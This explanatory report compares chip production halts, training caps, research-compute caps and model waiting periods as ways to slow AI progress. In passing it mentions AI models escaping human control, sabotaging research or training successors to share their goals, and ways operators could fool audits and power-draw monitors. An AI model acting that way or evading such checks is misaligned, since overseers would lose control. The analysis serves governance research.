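The largest plausible supply shock is a conflict over Taiwan. Bloomberg Economics estimates that losing access to the island's factories would cut the world's supply of cutting-edge processors by 62% and of less advanced ones by 31%. In its war scenario, trade restrictions and shipping problems worsen the shortage, and production of advanced electronics outside China falls by 75%, compared with 60% in a blockade.

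AI chips would probably be hit harder than these averages suggest. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) says TSMC's Taiwanese operations do nearly all of the leading-edge processor production and packaging. Losing the packaging plants might be as serious as losing the fabs, since processors from other countries would need packaging too. Four sources of compute would remain:

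- **The United States** would have TSMC's fab in Arizona and whatever Intel could produce.
- **South Korea** would have Samsung's processor fabs, and Samsung and SK Hynix make much of the memory that AI chips need. But Bloomberg Economics expects a war to disrupt Korean shipping badly and to shrink the country's economy by 23% in the first year.
- **China** would keep most of its own, less advanced production, according to *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, though it too would lose the chips and materials it gets from Taiwan.
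- **The installed stock** would keep running wherever it was out of the fighting. Most AI data centers are in the United States, so American companies could start the shortage with a large advantage.

Nobody has published a careful estimate of how many new AI chips these factories could make together. *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, an amateur simulation of the race between American and Chinese developers, assumes that the two countries' domestic production would total 10% or less of the former world market. If 10% is right, the stock of chips would grow by around 6% a year instead of the normal 150%, because the past year's production makes up about 60% of today's stock. Failures of older chips might cancel out even that increase.

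So a war could come close to halting chip production entirely, though it would be a terrible way to do it. Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war between the United States and China would cost the world economy $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6% of its output. American output would fall by 6.6%, and perhaps by more if AI investment collapsed and dragged down the stock market. AI companies might then struggle to pay for the remaining chips.

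A war might also make governments more eager to build powerful AI. *Taiwan war timelines* suggests that if American or Chinese leaders came to see AI as decisive during a war, they might start secret crash programs, with little room for safety research or cooperation. A wartime chip shortage could therefore come with more reckless use of the chips that remain. A halt that both countries agreed to should avoid this problem.

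Bloomberg Economics thinks the risk of a war over Taiwan is rising, though it doesn't consider one imminent. A prediction market quoted in *Taiwan war timelines* put the chance of an invasion before 2030 at around 37%. The post criticizes AI forecasts for usually leaving out such a conflict or including it only as a reaction to AI.

### Why smaller shocks mostly miss AI

The war in Iran, which began at the end of February 2026, shows how well AI can withstand a smaller shock. The war mostly closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, and cut off about 20% of the world's liquefied natural gas and a third of its helium. Chip factories need both, because Taiwan, Japan and South Korea get 30% to 40% of their electricity from gas, and the factories use helium to cool wafers.

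In April, while the strait was still largely closed, Epoch AI judged that even many more months of closure were unlikely to interrupt AI chip production, mainly because AI chips are extremely profitable. TSMC spent around $3 billion on electricity in 2024, less than 3% of its revenue. Power prices would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten its fabs, while gas prices in Europe and Asia had risen about 70%. If Taiwan had to ration electricity, its government would probably cut off other businesses first. Chipmakers could also outbid most other buyers of helium, though Epoch AI was less confident about this.

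Data centers were more exposed. Higher energy costs could have stopped some planned projects in Europe and Asia, and attacks disrupted service at some data centers in the Gulf. The war also threatened Gulf investment in AI of tens of billions of dollars a year, though total spending on AI infrastructure may soon exceed $1 trillion a year.

An economist who said he wasn't an expert on war or energy made this forecast quickly, and he assumed the conflict wouldn't escalate dramatically. Later data fit the forecast well, since the compute stock still grew 2.6-fold in the year to November.

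The memory shortage of 2026 has a different cause, demand outrunning supply, but a similar result. AI companies are still short of memory, but many phone buyers are going without a new phone. The market research firm IDC estimates that supply agreements and AI orders now take about half of the available memory capacity. It expects the average smartphone to cost about 29% more in 2026, and phone and computer shipments to fall by about 14%, as Android Authority reported in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026).

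Partial shortages therefore mostly hurt buyers who can't pay as much as AI companies. To slow AI much, a shock has to remove something that AI companies can't replace by outbidding other buyers, such as advanced packaging. They already take about 90% of it, and new packaging plants take years to build. A similar loss of processor production might do less damage at first, because AI companies could bid for the 88% of output that goes to other buyers. That share is probably shrinking, as *Measured from the feed* projects that AI's share of advanced processor production will rise considerably with the move to newer manufacturing methods.

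### The cost to harmless uses

Halting AI chip production would also stop the supply to scientists, hospitals and weather services. Knaan Harpaz accepts this and expects a halt to cost trillions of dollars in total and probably cause a recession. He cites estimates that AI investment provided between 20% and 40% of American economic growth in 2025. He thinks the cost is worth paying if AI could cause a catastrophe, and expects a halt to cost even more in a few years, when more of the economy depends on AI spending.

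Supporters of a halt can reply that existing chips would continue to do their current work, so nobody would lose a service overnight. A government could also stop AI chip production without affecting laptops or phones. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a web page accompanying two MIRI researchers' book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that AI chips are specialized products for data centers, tens to thousands of times better at AI work than the processors in standard computers. Phone buyers might even benefit, because memory makers would have spare capacity.

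These replies don't help a university that wants more AI chips next year. It would have to compete for a fixed stock with companies that can pay far more, and it would probably lose. Without rationing, a halt could restrict harmless uses more than dangerous ones.

A quota could include an allowance for research and medicine, like the allowances for controlled drugs. But governments would then have to inspect how people use chips again, to make sure that a hospital's chips don't end up training a frontier model. Krueger's inference-only chips would avoid some of that inspection. They would suit a hospital that wants to run an approved model, but not a scientist who needs to train a new one or run a simulation.

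### The clusters that already exist

After a production halt, the largest known data center could still do a training run seven times the size of Grok 4's. If the next large run could be catastrophic, a halt alone offers almost no protection.

Knaan Harpaz replies that a halt would still prevent later generations of training runs, which would need more chips than anyone has. If runs kept growing fivefold a year, as they have since 2020, they would go from the size of Grok 4's to seven times that in about 14 months. After that, a developer would have to combine several data centers, accept much longer runs or rely on better software. The room for growth may be smaller if companies have already done larger runs in secret.

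Scher and colleagues estimate that existing chips have a useful life of only a few years, so a long halt would also eventually shrink the stock. The stock would shrink little in the first year or two, since most of the chips are new.

Better software is harder to stop. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) looked at how much compute researchers needed to develop past improvements, and concluded that hardware limits alone probably wouldn't slow such progress dramatically. Limits might slow it if they held developers to 10 to 100 times less hardware than was used to train frontier models in 2025, but a production halt would leave the leading developers far above that level.

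For these reasons, even people who favor a halt usually want to control existing chips as well. *AI breakout time* says an effective pause would need to monitor them, and Krueger wants to replace them eventually. Monitoring would bring back most of the inspections that a halt avoids, but the stock of chips would stop growing, so inspectors could finish a list of the world's large clusters and keep it up to date. Under a training cap, the compute they had to watch would more than double every year.

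## The case for limiting research compute or combining limits

Some people who want to slow AI down think governments should limit the compute that a few companies use for research and leave everyone else's alone, instead of capping training runs or halting chip production. A training cap misses most research compute, while a production halt also restricts hospitals and ordinary customers.

The idea gained support in 2026, mainly because AI models do a growing share of AI research. If a model helps design its successor, and the successor is even better at designing models, progress could become too fast for people to follow. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement, and an extremely rapid version of it an intelligence explosion. The loop could run largely on experiments and coding agents that use existing chips, so neither halting chip production nor capping training runs would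 necessarily stop it.

Supporters usually want to control the speed of AI progress rather than stop it. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers this more sensible than a pause but complains that "no one knows what that means" in practice. The proposals below are attempts to make the idea concrete.

### A cap, a tax and a backstop

In June 2026, Felipe Calero, who blogs as felipecalerof, proposed combining three limits. Each company would have a hard cap on the total compute it could use for research in a year. It would also pay a tax on research compute, at a rate that rises as the company approaches its cap. A separate training cap would limit the size of any single run.

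The hard cap is meant for catastrophic risks, such as a model that escapes human control. These risks could appear suddenly, at a level of capability nobody can predict, so Calero wants progress to be slow enough for tests to detect a dangerous ability as it emerges.

The tax is meant for harms that grow more gradually and that society needs time to adapt to. It would let the most valuable research go ahead while making less valuable research too expensive, and it would apply only above a threshold high enough to spare small developers. But a government can't easily predict how much research a given tax would prevent. Companies would also be willing to pay more as their research became more productive, so the tax would slow them less over time.

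The training cap is partly there to stop a company from spending its whole annual allowance on one enormous run. It would also take effect sooner, since cutting research takes a while to result in weaker models. And a company that wanted to cheat could disguise experiments as work for customers more easily than it could disguise a giant training run.

Calero wants regulators to be able to adjust these limits. He thinks preparation is most useful shortly before a dangerous capability arrives, when researchers can study models that almost have it, so a full pause might come too early and waste the time it provides. Companies could earn a higher research cap by showing that they can handle faster progress safely, which would give them a commercial reason to do safety research.

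He leaves out limits on chip factories because he thinks the collateral damage would be overwhelming. He also opposes data center moratoriums because they would hold back narrow scientific tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. This is also a fair criticism of any chip limit without exemptions.

Calero points out several of the gaps in his plan. A company could split itself into smaller ones, each with its own allowance. Caps that affect only the leaders would help their competitors catch up, which makes some risks worse. Research also spreads through published papers and between companies, so governments might need a cap for the whole field. He doesn't suggest a number for the cap or a rate for the tax.

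### A research cap that outsiders can check

The AI Futures Project did suggest numbers in August. Companies would spend at least 70% of their compute on serving customers and at least 25% on safety research that they publish, which leaves no more than 5% for everything else. In November, Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, worked out how outsiders could check such percentages. Their plan has five steps:

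1. The developer logs every job on its chips, including who started it, how long it ran, and which model, code or data it used. If an AI agent launched the job, the log identifies the agent.
2. The developer converts the hours on different chips into a common unit. AI classifiers and human reviewers then separate capabilities research from everything else. Capabilities research includes experiments on better algorithms, generating training data, training stronger models, and any coding agents that help with these.
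3. The developer publishes the resulting shares, perhaps every two weeks. It adds an estimate of the error and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capabilities research.
4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.
5. The developer keeps capabilities research below an agreed share of its compute and gives the rest to customers and safety research.

Dean and Larsen want companies to publish these reports where lying has consequences. They would start with the safety frameworks that California law already requires, and later move to financial filings or a dedicated law. They illustrate the change with an invented company:

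| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Safety and other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

(Some work for customers also produces training data. Counting it as capabilities research brings the totals to 66% and 20%.)

This company spends a larger share of its compute on research than OpenAI did in 2025, and its share may be closer to Anthropic's. A company that already used half its compute to serve customers would have less to move out of research, so the cap would slow it less.

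Customers would gain a lot, and demand for AI services is so high that companies could probably sell most of the compute they took away from research. The think tank IFP has proposed a conditional version that would move resources from automated AI research to spreading existing AI once the research passed set risk thresholds.

In the blog version of the plan, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. That start date was optimistic, since it was only about six weeks after they published. The estimate also assumes that companies comply, or that auditors catch the ones that don't. They wrote the plan quickly and say they aren't very confident in any particular detail. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to spend it negotiating something that lasts longer.

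A cap set as a percentage of a company's compute also allows more research compute as the company buys more chips. Lowering research's share from 66% to 15% cuts research compute by more than three quarters. But if the company's total compute grows 2.5-fold a year, its research compute returns to its original level after about 19 months. It takes 13 months if total compute grows fourfold a year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025. Regulators could prevent this by lowering the percentage every year, by capping the amount of research compute, as Calero suggests, or by limiting the supply of chips as well.

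There is also some doubt about whether compute for safety research should come from capabilities research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, built an economic model of a lab that divides its chips among capabilities research, safety research and customers. If the lab moves compute from customers to safety research early on, the chance of a catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%, depending on the chance assumed at full speed. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research lowered the chance by less than one additional percentage point.

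Taken at face value, this result suggests doing nearly the opposite of what the table shows, where customers gain the most. But the result depends on how quickly extra compute produces useful safety knowledge, which nobody has measured well. Taking compute from customers also wouldn't change when new capabilities arrive, so it wouldn't give governments any of the negotiating time that Larsen and Dean want.

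### Waiting before a new model does research

In his November essay, Amodei proposes slowing the feedback loop by restricting which models can do research. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has committed to a 14-day version as an experiment.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimated the effects with the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

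| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

Lifland's figures are medians with a wide spread. For the longer wait, he generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model. The two analyses agree fairly well, but both depend on the same model being roughly right, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

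The delays are short because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and Gould and Bostock point out that this rule would gain much less time than that. A longer wait would do more. In August, the AI Futures Project suggested about nine months, partly because that would also postpone the point at which a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals.

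elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, judge research caps to be about as good as waiting periods, or slightly better. They would ideally use both, because a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period has more of its benefits later. That makes sense. A model from two months ago is nearly as good as the newest one today, but it would be far behind if models were improving every week. They think the choice is close enough that supporters should push for whichever is politically easier.

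Waiting periods need much of the same auditing as compute caps, even though they look simpler. Lifland (2026) explains in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that auditors would have to confirm that no internal job runs the new model, and that the company isn't getting research done through its own public product or with a competitor's newer model. These checks don't help if the company has chips that the auditors don't know about. Lifland thinks the same problem affects almost every limit short of switching the chips off.

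### Telling capabilities research from safety research

A lot of AI research improves both capabilities and safety. For instance, training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it safer, but also makes it a better product and research assistant. Under a cap on capabilities research, companies would have a strong incentive to describe such work as safety research.

Dean and Larsen respond by applying the cap to any work that improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety, so some valuable safety research would be capped too. They admit that many cases would be unclear, but argue that the exact boundary matters little as long as companies can't make large capability gains with compute the cap doesn't cover.

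They also admit that their basic audit isn't good enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under great pressure to cheat. With extra measures, they think auditors could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company capped at 15% could use 21% undetected, 40% more than allowed. Even then, the hypothetical company would be doing less than a third of the capabilities research it did before.

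The AI Futures Project's August proposal mostly avoids the question. A company could decide what to do with its 25% for safety research, but it would have to publish all the code and results, with limited exceptions. This would discourage capabilities work, because the company wouldn't want to give valuable discoveries to its competitors, and outsiders would notice if it was obviously working on capabilities. The rule seems easier to enforce, because auditors only have to check whether the company has published the work. But any capability improvements in the published research would be available to everyone, including developers in countries without a cap.

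Calero's cap covers all research, so auditors wouldn't need to identify safety work. They would still need to separate research compute from compute used to serve customers. Calero would count any compute that the company controls and that benefits its research. As a rough check, auditors could subtract the compute used to serve customers from the company's total. Under this cap, safety researchers would have to compete with other researchers for the same allowance, unless regulators granted the company extra compute for safety work.

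Measuring the hardware from outside can help auditors enforce part of a research cap. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current that a GPU drew while it was idle, training or running a model. A detector that had learned only the permitted patterns flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, even when the operator tried to disguise it. An operator could fool the detector, though, by secretly training during the recording it learned from. The current also can't show whether a coding agent is working for a customer or on the company's next model. To enforce the whole cap, auditors would need to inspect the company's internal records, which is far more intrusive than counting the chips that leave a factory.

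### Plan A

The most detailed plan for limiting chips and their use together is Plan A, from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026. In the scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents this as a recommendation, not a forecast.

The plan's *Executive summary* says that countries first declare their AI chips and temporarily stop all new training runs. They can verify the stop by checking that the chips are only running existing models. After long negotiations, training resumes under a rule called total research transparency, which requires frontier companies to publish their algorithms. Each government can then see what the other country's researchers are doing, while conversations with customers stay private.

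Under Plan A, as in the MIRI draft, auditors follow new chips from the factory to monitored sites. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the United States could be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips were in such sites, and China would know where almost all American chips were. But even 1.5% of the H100-equivalents that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 would be about 200,000, enough to repeat Grok 4's training run in roughly a month if someone hid them in one place. The plan relies on open research to keep the monitored projects ahead of any secret one.

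Chip factories keep working under Plan A, so the compute stock continues to grow. Governments limit that growth with tradable permits, aiming for an economy that no more than doubles each year. They also try to slow algorithmic progress, so that most improvement comes from chips they can count. In the mid-2030s, once AI can outperform top human experts at nearly everything, countries pause again. They keep AI at that level while it helps with safety research, until the safety problems are solved.

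The additional chips would be dangerous if the deal collapsed, so the plan would make the newer ones easy to destroy, for example by giving each country a kill switch for the other's new data centers or by building those centers in third countries. The plan's term for this is "mutually assured compute destruction".

David (in Somerville) (2026) reports in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools for checking how chips are used aren't ready to deploy. If governments agreed to pause training today, they would probably have to shut data centers down and rely on inspectors and satellites.

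Some critics think Plan A gives researchers too much freedom. One commenter under the AI Futures Project's launch post argues that publishing research will help someone discover an algorithm efficient enough to build superintelligence on modest hardware, and wants legal limits on what researchers can tell each other. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's authors, replies that such limits would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another commenter thinks the danger is less likely, saying that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute, but gives no source for that number.

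A participant from Lightcone, an organization whose staff worked on the scenario for months, would rather restrict the supply of chips. Algorithmic research would continue, but a severe shortage of compute would slow it down. The participant thinks this alone could often gain 15 to 30 years, compared with the ten in the scenario, though no published model supports that guess.

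## Which pause slows AI capabilities more

Over a few years, a production halt probably slows AI more than a training cap set at the size of today's largest runs, because it also limits the chips available for experiments and automated researchers. How much this matters depends on whether better software requires more chips, and researchers disagree widely about that. The level of the cap matters at least as much, since a cap well below today's largest runs can slow AI more than a halt.

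### What a tenfold cut in compute would do

Many estimates of how restrictions would slow AI come from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. The model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), predicts when AI will reach milestones such as full coding automation and superintelligence. A variant estimates what would happen if a leading developer suddenly had only a tenth of its research compute and cut experiments, automated researchers and final training runs in equal proportion.

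The variant measures capability by effective compute, *E*, which builds up over time:

*E*′ = *T* × *S*.

Here *E*′ is the effective compute a developer adds per year, *T* is the number of FLOP it spends on training per year, and *S* is software efficiency. Software efficiency grows at a relative rate of

*S*′/*S* = *R*/*S*^β,

where *R* is research effort, which depends on both compute and labor. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is high, every improvement makes the next one much harder.

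In the variant, a better algorithm helps only the training that comes after it. This is more realistic than multiplying all past training compute by today's software efficiency, because a new algorithm doesn't improve training that finished years ago. A developer that loses most of its chips also keeps the models it has already trained, so its capability doesn't suddenly fall by a factor of ten.

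Effective compute (*E*) grows at the relative rate *TS*/*E*, where *T* is training compute and *S* is software efficiency, so a tenfold cut in training compute makes progress ten times slower at first. Software keeps improving while *E* barely grows, so the growth rate partly recovers, until *E* is growing as fast as *S*. Progress then stays slower by a roughly constant factor, which had a median of about 6 in simulations, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. If the cut comes two years before AI can automate coding, the median is about 5.

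Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving today. The result also depends on how much additional compute helps research, which the modelers estimated by polling AI researchers. The true slowdown may be somewhat larger, because the model treats all training as one continuous run. Some advances require a developer to train a new AI model from scratch, which takes much longer with a tenth of the chips.

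The factor of 6 is the slowdown relative to a developer whose compute and staff stay constant. A production halt by itself only holds compute constant, so this slowdown would come on top of the one from the halt.

### Cutting training without cutting research

The calculation below extends the published model with separate factors for training and other research, which are needed to estimate the effect of a training cap. Suppose training compute falls by a factor of *c* and research effort by a factor of *n*.

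Once progress has settled down, *E* and *S* grow at the same rate:

*TS*/*E* = *R*/*S*^β, which means *S*^(1+β) = *RE*/*T*.

Now compare a restricted developer with an unrestricted one at the same capability, *E*. The restricted developer has *T*/*c* and *R*/*n*, so it needs software that is (*c*/*n*)^(1/(1+β)) times as good to get there. It has less research effort, and it has already used up more of the easy ideas. Its progress is therefore slower by a factor of

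*N* = *n* × (*c*/*n*)^(β/(1+β)) = (*n* × *c*^β)^(1/(1+β)).

With *c* = 10, *n* = 10^0.6 (about 4) and β = 0.8, the formula roughly reproduces the published result. These values are only illustrative.

| What the tenfold cut applies to | *c* | *n* | Progress slows by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and other research | 10 | 4 | 6.0 |
| Training only | 10 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Other research only | 1 | 4 | 2.2 |

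The two partial effects multiply (2.8 × 2.2 is about 6), so cutting both kinds of compute has a much larger effect than cutting either alone.

The training cut slows capabilities more than the research cut, even though companies spend most of their research compute on things other than training. This is because a tenfold cut in experiments and automated researchers reduces research effort less than tenfold, since human researchers remain and can choose their experiments more carefully. The ranking reverses when β is below 0.6. If ideas didn't get harder to find at all, a limit on training alone would have no lasting effect on the speed of progress, because better software would make up for it.

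The training-only figure applies to a large cut in all kinds of training, including post-training. A cap at the size of today's largest runs would not reduce training at first.

### A halt is a cut that deepens every year

A production halt leaves developers further and further behind the compute they would otherwise have had, though it takes nothing away on the first day. If the stock of compute would normally grow 2.5-fold a year, they have 40% of the normal amount after one year, 16% after two, 10% after about two and a half, and 6% after three. Capping training runs at today's size creates the same shortage for final runs, but experiments and automated researchers keep getting new chips.

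The AI Futures Model gives an idea of how much a halt might slow AI. With the settings preferred by Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Plan A's authors, AI fully automates coding in 2030 and becomes superintelligent 1.33 years later. If training and experiment compute stop growing at the start of 2027, automating coding takes about four times as long from that point, until 2039, and superintelligence takes more than another five years.

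A later halt delays coding automation much less. If growth stops at the start of 2029, coding automation arrives in March 2031, only about a year late, because developers already have two more years' worth of chips and are close to the milestone when the halt begins. Going from coding automation to superintelligence still takes about four years, three times as long as normal.

A related simulation shows the same pattern for an attack that destroys 90% of the leading developer's compute and damages the supply chain. The attack delays superintelligence by about 7.5 years if it happens early, but by only six months if it happens just before a superintelligent model would have finished training.

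Halting chip production slows software progress gradually because it affects software indirectly, by limiting the compute available for experiments. The forecasters estimate that ten times as much experiment compute raises research effort about 2.5-fold, while a hundred times as much coding labor raises it only two- or threefold. Given how fast each has been growing, experiment compute accounts for about 70% of the growth in research effort. If experiment compute stops growing, software initially improves as fast as before, then gradually slows toward 30% of its normal rate. Over the first 12 years, it might average about half its normal rate.

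If hardware and software normally contribute equally to progress, a long halt in chip production would remove the hardware half and about half of the software half, leaving AI to advance at a quarter of its normal speed. Capping training runs at today's size would remove only the hardware half. By this reasoning, AI would advance twice as fast under the cap as under the halt, at least if the pauses lasted a decade. Over two years, the difference would be smaller.

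### The time-horizon forecast

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) ties progress even more closely to chips. It measures capability by the "time horizon" that the AI evaluation group METR uses, which is how long a person would need for the software tasks a model can complete half the time. The time horizon of leading models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

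Their model uses the same rule for software as the one above, except that research effort depends only on experiment compute, so adding people or AI researchers can't make up for missing experiments. It also assumes that training and experiment compute grow at the same rate. The time horizon then grows in proportion to total research compute, so halving the growth rate of research compute also halves that of the time horizon.

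To check the theory, Whitfill and colleagues looked at the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families. Models within each family use about the same algorithms but took different amounts of compute to train. If the theory is right, a graph of time horizon against training compute, with both scales logarithmic, should show a straight line for each family, and the lines should have the same slope.

The fit was good over about four orders of magnitude of compute. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups of data points, and 95% after adjusting for models trained on too little data for their size. Ten times as much training compute made the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. But the line flattened somewhat at the top, the test covered only two families, and the researchers inferred many of the time horizons from other benchmarks. They call the results consistent with their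 theory but not decisive.

The forecast is based on OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute grows about as fast as before until 2028 and then slows down. Models would reach a one-month time horizon in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. If the models had to succeed 80% of the time instead of half the time, the delay would be seven years. If the flattening at the top of the graph is real, the delays get longer, and a one-week horizon would arrive seven years late instead of two.

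This forecast concerns slower growth in compute, but its equations can also compare the two pauses. The growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to

(growth of training compute) + 0.95 × (growth of experiment compute),

where 0.95 is an estimate for OpenAI that Whitfill and colleagues cite. A cap at today's size removes the first term, which is about half of the total. A halt removes both, so progress would eventually stop. It would take a while to stop, though, because researchers could keep finding improvements with the chips they had.

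When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the model, halving the growth of compute slowed the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Extending that calculation to the two pauses implies that a cap would eventually remove roughly two-thirds of the growth and a halt about nine-tenths. A halt still slows growth more, but by a smaller margin, because new software depends partly on people.

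From 2019 to 2025, compute, staff and time horizons grew steadily together, so we can't tell from the historical data which drove progress. The model also rules out a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI researchers improve software faster and faster without new chips. That assumption was contestable in November 2025 and is harder to defend now that companies use AI agents for much of their research.

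### Whether better software needs more chips

If AI can replace human researchers, a company could use far more research labor than it can hire. People disagree about how much those AI researchers could achieve with a fixed number of chips.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines a formula that economists use for two inputs that can only partly replace each other. With equal weights on labor *L* and compute *K*, research output is

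(½*L*^ρ + ½*K*^ρ)^(1/ρ).

If ρ is negative, each input eventually limits the benefit of adding more of the other. With ρ = −0.2 and today's labor and compute both set to 1, unlimited labor would raise output to 2^5, or 32, so even unlimited AI researchers could make software progress only about 30 times faster without more chips. Compute does limit progress in this model, but the limit is high enough that software could still advance extremely fast during a production halt.

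Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that fully automating AI research would make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as it was from 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8. If software efficiency was tripling each year in that period, an eightfold speedup means it would grow about 6,600-fold a year (3^8). Losing 2.5-fold annual growth in chips would then directly reduce the speed of progress by less than a tenth. A chip production halt that began after full automation would therefore have little effect for some time, and a cap on training runs at today's size would have even less.

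These estimates depend largely on surveys and theory, because no company has fully automated its research. The closest thing to direct evidence is the internal Anthropic information used in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

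METR estimates that Anthropic's research sped up over the past year and that AI caused 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks AI's share is less than half. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so the company has a good reason to give them more chips. Some of AI's apparent effect therefore comes from the additional chips. Tadepalli concludes that this favors rules that restrict research compute.

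Tadepalli illustrates the argument with a formula in which software progress is proportional to

(labor)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45.

According to this formula, a developer with a tenth of the research compute would make progress on software 2.8 times more slowly. But it could offset a year of lost chip growth with about 2.1 times as much research labor. Companies can't double their human staff every year without hiring less capable people, but AI agents might provide that much labor easily.

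During a halt, the agents would have to run on existing chips, but models keep getting cheaper to run. If the cost of running a model at a given level of capability falls threefold a year, as *The Price of Progress* estimated, a fixed set of chips can run three times as many equally capable agents each year. That would more than make up for the lost 2.5-fold growth in chips. AI Futures Project expects such improvements to continue even if governments prohibited all frontier training and made companies use their compute to serve customers.

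Experiments are harder to replace. More efficient inference doesn't reduce the compute needed to train a test model, and using more agents will increase the demand for tests. The AI Futures Model assumes that additional coding labor alone can raise research effort at most 15-fold, however many agents a company uses.

The evidence suggests that software progress depends heavily, but not entirely, on chips. Halting chip production should slow this progress noticeably, while capping training runs at today's size should barely slow it. The halt's advantage will probably shrink if AI agents learn to get more out of each experiment.

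### Two restrictions already under way

Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay restricts one kind of training while other research continues. Lifland estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 6% of the delay's length, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic can keep experimenting and improving its existing models during the delay, then start the postponed run with better software.

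This estimate is a poor guide to a long training cap, because the delay doesn't limit the size of the run. But it does suggest that briefly pausing pretraining achieves very little if research continues.

The other example is an American rule that, on November 19, began requiring licenses for Chinese companies to use large amounts of advanced American chips in overseas data centers. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, normally has a major release every six months. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that the company expects the gap between major releases to grow to 12 months or more if it loses its overseas compute entirely.

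With the illustrative values above, progress would halve if a developer lost about 60% of its compute for both training and other research. Moonshot's expectation is consistent with that if somewhat more than half of its chips are abroad, but the report doesn't give the proportion. The comparison is also inexact because Moonshot would lose chips it already uses, whereas a production halt would only prevent it from getting more.

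Chinese developers are also finding it harder to train their models on the answers of more capable American ones, because American companies have been getting better at preventing this practice, known as distillation. One source said this was partly why Z.ai had fallen behind schedule with its next flagship, GLM-5.5. The model has about 3 trillion parameters, and the chip rule could push its release into 2027.

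Z.ai has meanwhile released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. If that is true, better software has already made up for some of the delay. It is also too early to separate the effects of the chip rule and the distillation measures, and Moonshot's longer interval is still a forecast.

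### The two-year pause with research included

In the earlier two-year example, software improved tenfold a year under both pauses, and each pause gained the world about 7 months.

A more realistic version lets new chips contribute to research. Suppose that, without a pause, research effort grows just fast enough to keep software improving tenfold a year even though ideas get harder to find, again with β = 0.8. Capping training runs at today's size leaves this growth in research effort unchanged, while halting chip production removes whatever part of it would have come from new chips.

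| Share of research growth that comes from new chips | Software improvement during the halt | Months gained by the halt if new models start from scratch | Months gained by the halt if developers keep training old models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100-fold | 7 | 6 |
| 30% | 38-fold | 10 | 8 |
| 70% | 13-fold | 14 | 11 |
| All | 7-fold | 17 | 12 |

The 30% row uses the same illustrative values as the calculation of the tenfold cut. The 70% row uses the AI Futures forecasters' estimate, and the last row matches Whitfill and colleagues' assumption that only compute matters.

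The cap gains about 7 months in every row. It limits the total FLOP used to train a model, so developers can't get around it by training an old model for longer. The last column is lower because developers can get around a halt in chip production that way.

In the two middle rows, the halt gains one to seven months more than the cap, a modest advantage for a two-year pause. Software still improves at least sevenfold in every row, because developers keep the researchers, chips and ideas they already have during a halt.

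Both gains would be smaller if chip growth would have slowed anyway. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts such a slowdown, because larger projects take longer to build and investors want to see returns before they pay for the next one. If the chip stock would only have doubled each year, the 10-month gain in the 30% row falls to 8–9 months, and the cap's gain falls to 5–6 months.

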